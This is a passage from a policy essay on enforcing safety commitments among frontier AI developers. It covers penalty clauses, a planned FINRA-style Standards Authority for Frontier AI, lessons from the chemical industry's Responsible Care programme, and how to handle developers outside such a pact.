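A $150 million penalty might also fail in court. American courts enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is reasonable compared with the loss the parties expected or the loss the breach caused. They treat a much larger sum as a penalty and refuse to award it, because contract damages are meant to compensate the injured side, and punishment is the state's job. If Birch's late report cost Alder $2 million in extra checks on its own systems, a clause awarding 75 times as much would look like punishment.

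The members could defend a smaller sum by recording how they estimated the loss. For example, they might agree that a hidden intrusion gives each rival a 5 per cent chance of suffering a $200 million breach that a warning would have prevented. The expected loss would be $10 million for each rival, or $50 million for five. Courts are more willing to accept such estimates when losses are hard to prove, as these would be. Together with expulsion, a $50 million payment would deter Birch if the chance of discovery were at least one in three.

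English law would give the members more freedom to set penalties. Since 2015 English courts have asked whether a payment is out of all proportion to the injured side's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. In one of the two cases that set this test, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay had cost the car park's manager nothing directly. Developers have a strong interest in hearing about dangerous flaws, so arbitration in London under English law would probably be the safer choice.

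Public fines don't have to match anybody's loss, but some are far too small to deter a frontier developer. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation of the state's frontier AI law. If a violation gains the developer $50 million and has a 0.2 chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which would be more than enough to deter the same violation if the company expected a fine close to that amount.

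### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The industry body most likely to enforce the duties is an American standards body that doesn't exist yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, and wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on its board.

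Under this plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says submission would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

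Anthropic, Google and OpenAI originally wanted a federal oversight body, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese news report relaying the technology site The Information. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

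Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the discussions on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

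李 lists four planned functions for the Authority: supporting outside testing of models before deployment, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. The reporting rules could become a process duty with very little change if they included a deadline and somebody could punish a company for missing it.

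The largest gap in the plan for a Standards Authority is that it leaves unclear whether anyone could enforce the duties. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that reports of the plan don't set out any enforcement powers. The working group also hasn't settled whether the Authority should test models itself or leave testing to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of the group think has too few resources.

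Membership is undecided too. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though their models could come under the standards if they became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmark for deciding which models are capable enough, so its founders could set a threshold that covers a competitor or exempts one of their own products.

Candidates for its senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is a candidate for scientific adviser. METR would probably be among the first to seek accreditation as an auditor, so Barnes would have to stay out of the decision on its application.

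The Authority may have more power over auditors than over developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight body that could accredit auditors, withdraw their credentials, fine them and refer serious cases for enforcement. It warns that passing the necessary laws could take time. A private body could accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation without a new law. If the three founders hired only accredited auditors, an auditor that lost its accreditation would lose its best customers.

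No launch appears to have been announced, and no charter published, by early December 2026. Developers have meanwhile signed broader pledges. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms in November's Paris Call, which CeSIA, a French safety group, says lacks teeth. In December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

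### Why brokers obey FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit organization that writes rules for brokers, licenses them and is funded by their fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law, the Maloney Act, let brokers form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Joining was optional for decades, but since 1983 the law has required nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to one. FINRA is now the only general association of this kind, so a firm that it expels can't carry on that business.

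This threat backs FINRA's other powers. FINRA can demand records and testimony from any member, and suspend or bar people who refuse. It also requires brokers to report certain events, such as findings that they broke securities law, within 30 days, a process duty much like those proposed for AI developers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for failing to report tens of thousands of customer complaints. Robinhood paid because it could hardly have stayed in business otherwise.

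Two court decisions show how much this power depends on the law. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines, so a broker who has left the industry can often ignore one. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could lawfully close a company without government supervision.

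The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules, and members can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. This oversight makes FINRA slower but gives its decisions a legitimacy they would lack if competitors were simply judging each other.

The Standards Authority, as planned, would copy the organization but not the law behind it, so a developer it expelled could still sell its models. The developer would lose only information, reputation and perhaps some cautious customers. That loss would be closer in severity to the $100 million in the Birch example than to the end of the company. The founders could add to that loss by writing payments into their membership contract, within the limits that courts set on penalties.

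Even a strong self-regulator can miss a large fraud. FINRA and its predecessor received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before the SEC shut down his scheme in 2009. He had sold fraudulent certificates of deposit worth billions of dollars. FINRA's power to demand records helped little because its examiners didn't follow up the warnings.

### Responsible Care and its critics

The chemical industry had a self-regulator that couldn't or wouldn't punish its members. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared public anger and harsh new laws, much as reactor owners had after Three Mile Island. By the end of the decade their American trade association required its members to follow Responsible Care, a set of six codes covering about a hundred practices. Members reported their own progress without any required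 outside check, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tracked about 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each factory's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the weighted total with what a factory of the same size and type would usually emit. They used this measure to compare members with non-members and test whether members improved faster.

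King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They found that companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. A safety pact for AI could have the same problem, since membership would be most valuable to a developer with a poor reputation.

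Later research supports the result on pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that joining Responsible Care raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar factories outside it. However, in a companion study they found that the programme cut accidents by about 70 per cent.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own factory and kills its staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, unenforced promises work best where a company already has good reasons to keep them. An AI developer has good reasons to prevent a break-in at its data centre, but fewer to disclose a near miss that nobody else saw. Factories also report their own emissions, which makes the pollution results less certain.

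Sanctions seem to affect which companies join a programme as well as how members behave. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes in four industries. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than average, while a forestry programme with a real threat of expulsion attracted cleaner ones. This is encouraging for a pact with penalties, though the comparison covers few programmes, which also differed in other ways.

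### The case for and against self-regulation

Critics of AI self-regulation mostly worry about industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, but even public members can acquire interests in the industry over time.

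Karpf makes a similar argument about evaluators who work inside Anthropic. If they earn much less than the engineers they work alongside, they will eventually apply for the same jobs, and if Anthropic's investors match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on those investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. The comparison is a little harsh on METR, which takes no money from AI companies, but it would apply to an auditor that earned most of its income from three developers.

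Supporters reply that, for now, the realistic alternative is no enforcement. Bills in Congress were unlikely to pass in 2026, according to Claims Journal, and the White House had asked the companies to act first. A private body can also pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which governments struggle to do. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a hybrid with private-sector salaries and public enforcement powers.

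Many supporters want more than pure self-regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all favoured bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to systems they judged too dangerous. Amodei's November essay proposes putting much of this into law. Its five principles, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

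The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a voluntary body leads to a legal one or replaces it. Both have happened. Brokers' associations existed for 45 years before membership became compulsory, but they had a statute and a government supervisor from the start. Basu reports that David Sacks treated the White House Accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". A new Authority could likewise be used to argue that no law is needed. Its founders could guard against this with a charter that requires it to submit to a federal supervisor as soon as Congress creates one.

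The Council on Foreign Relations article also proposes separating the work, with neutral funders paying for the standards that define a safe or adequately tested model and the industry paying only for shared testing equipment. That would be considerably better than the current plan, in which three competitors would write the standards and presumably pay for them. But someone neutral would have to provide the money, and the body would still attract spies.

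### Developers outside the pact

A private body can't bind a company that doesn't join. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three groups that would not be bound: providers that don't join, organizations that run models on their own computers, and people who modify open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could all be outside the Standards Authority when it opens.

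Chinese developers are the hardest to bring in. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) covered the growing support for Hassabis's plan in the same week as the surprise over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and signs that President Xi would continue to back open models. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government is likely to let a body founded by three American companies inspect Moonshot's records. But Chinese developers already have some similar duties. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that resemble Western ones.

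These parallel systems could exchange warnings without a common enforcer. Each country's intermediary could pass on technical descriptions of dangerous flaws without naming companies, much as the United States and Russia exchange notices of missile launches. Neither side could prove that the other had held something back, so this would work only for dangers that both want to avoid.

Developers of open-weight models can still test them and give notice before release, so those duties still make sense. But after release, developers can't see what the models do on other people's computers or withdraw them if something goes wrong. Reporting duties for these models should therefore fall on the cloud companies that run them for customers, because those companies have logs, though no one would report on copies that people run privately.

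Governments, customers and insurers can press companies to join. The European Union's rules already apply to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it is based, and the most capable open-weight models are not exempt from the duties on systemic risk. In the United States, federal agencies could buy only from members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, ideally from an insurer they own jointly, which could then require the developers it insures to follow the common rules. This would resemble the arrangement among nuclear reactor owners and would reach any developer that wanted to do business in the United States.

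Until something like this exists, members need to know what happens if an outsider pulls ahead. A 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States limited the size of their battleships, but let them build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did so. They used that clause in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. A pact between developers could include a similar clause for holds on release, which put members at a disadvantage when rivals carry on. The clause shouldn't cover the duty to report incidents, because a member loses little by continuing to warn the others, and an outsider's reckless model would make those warnings more valuable.
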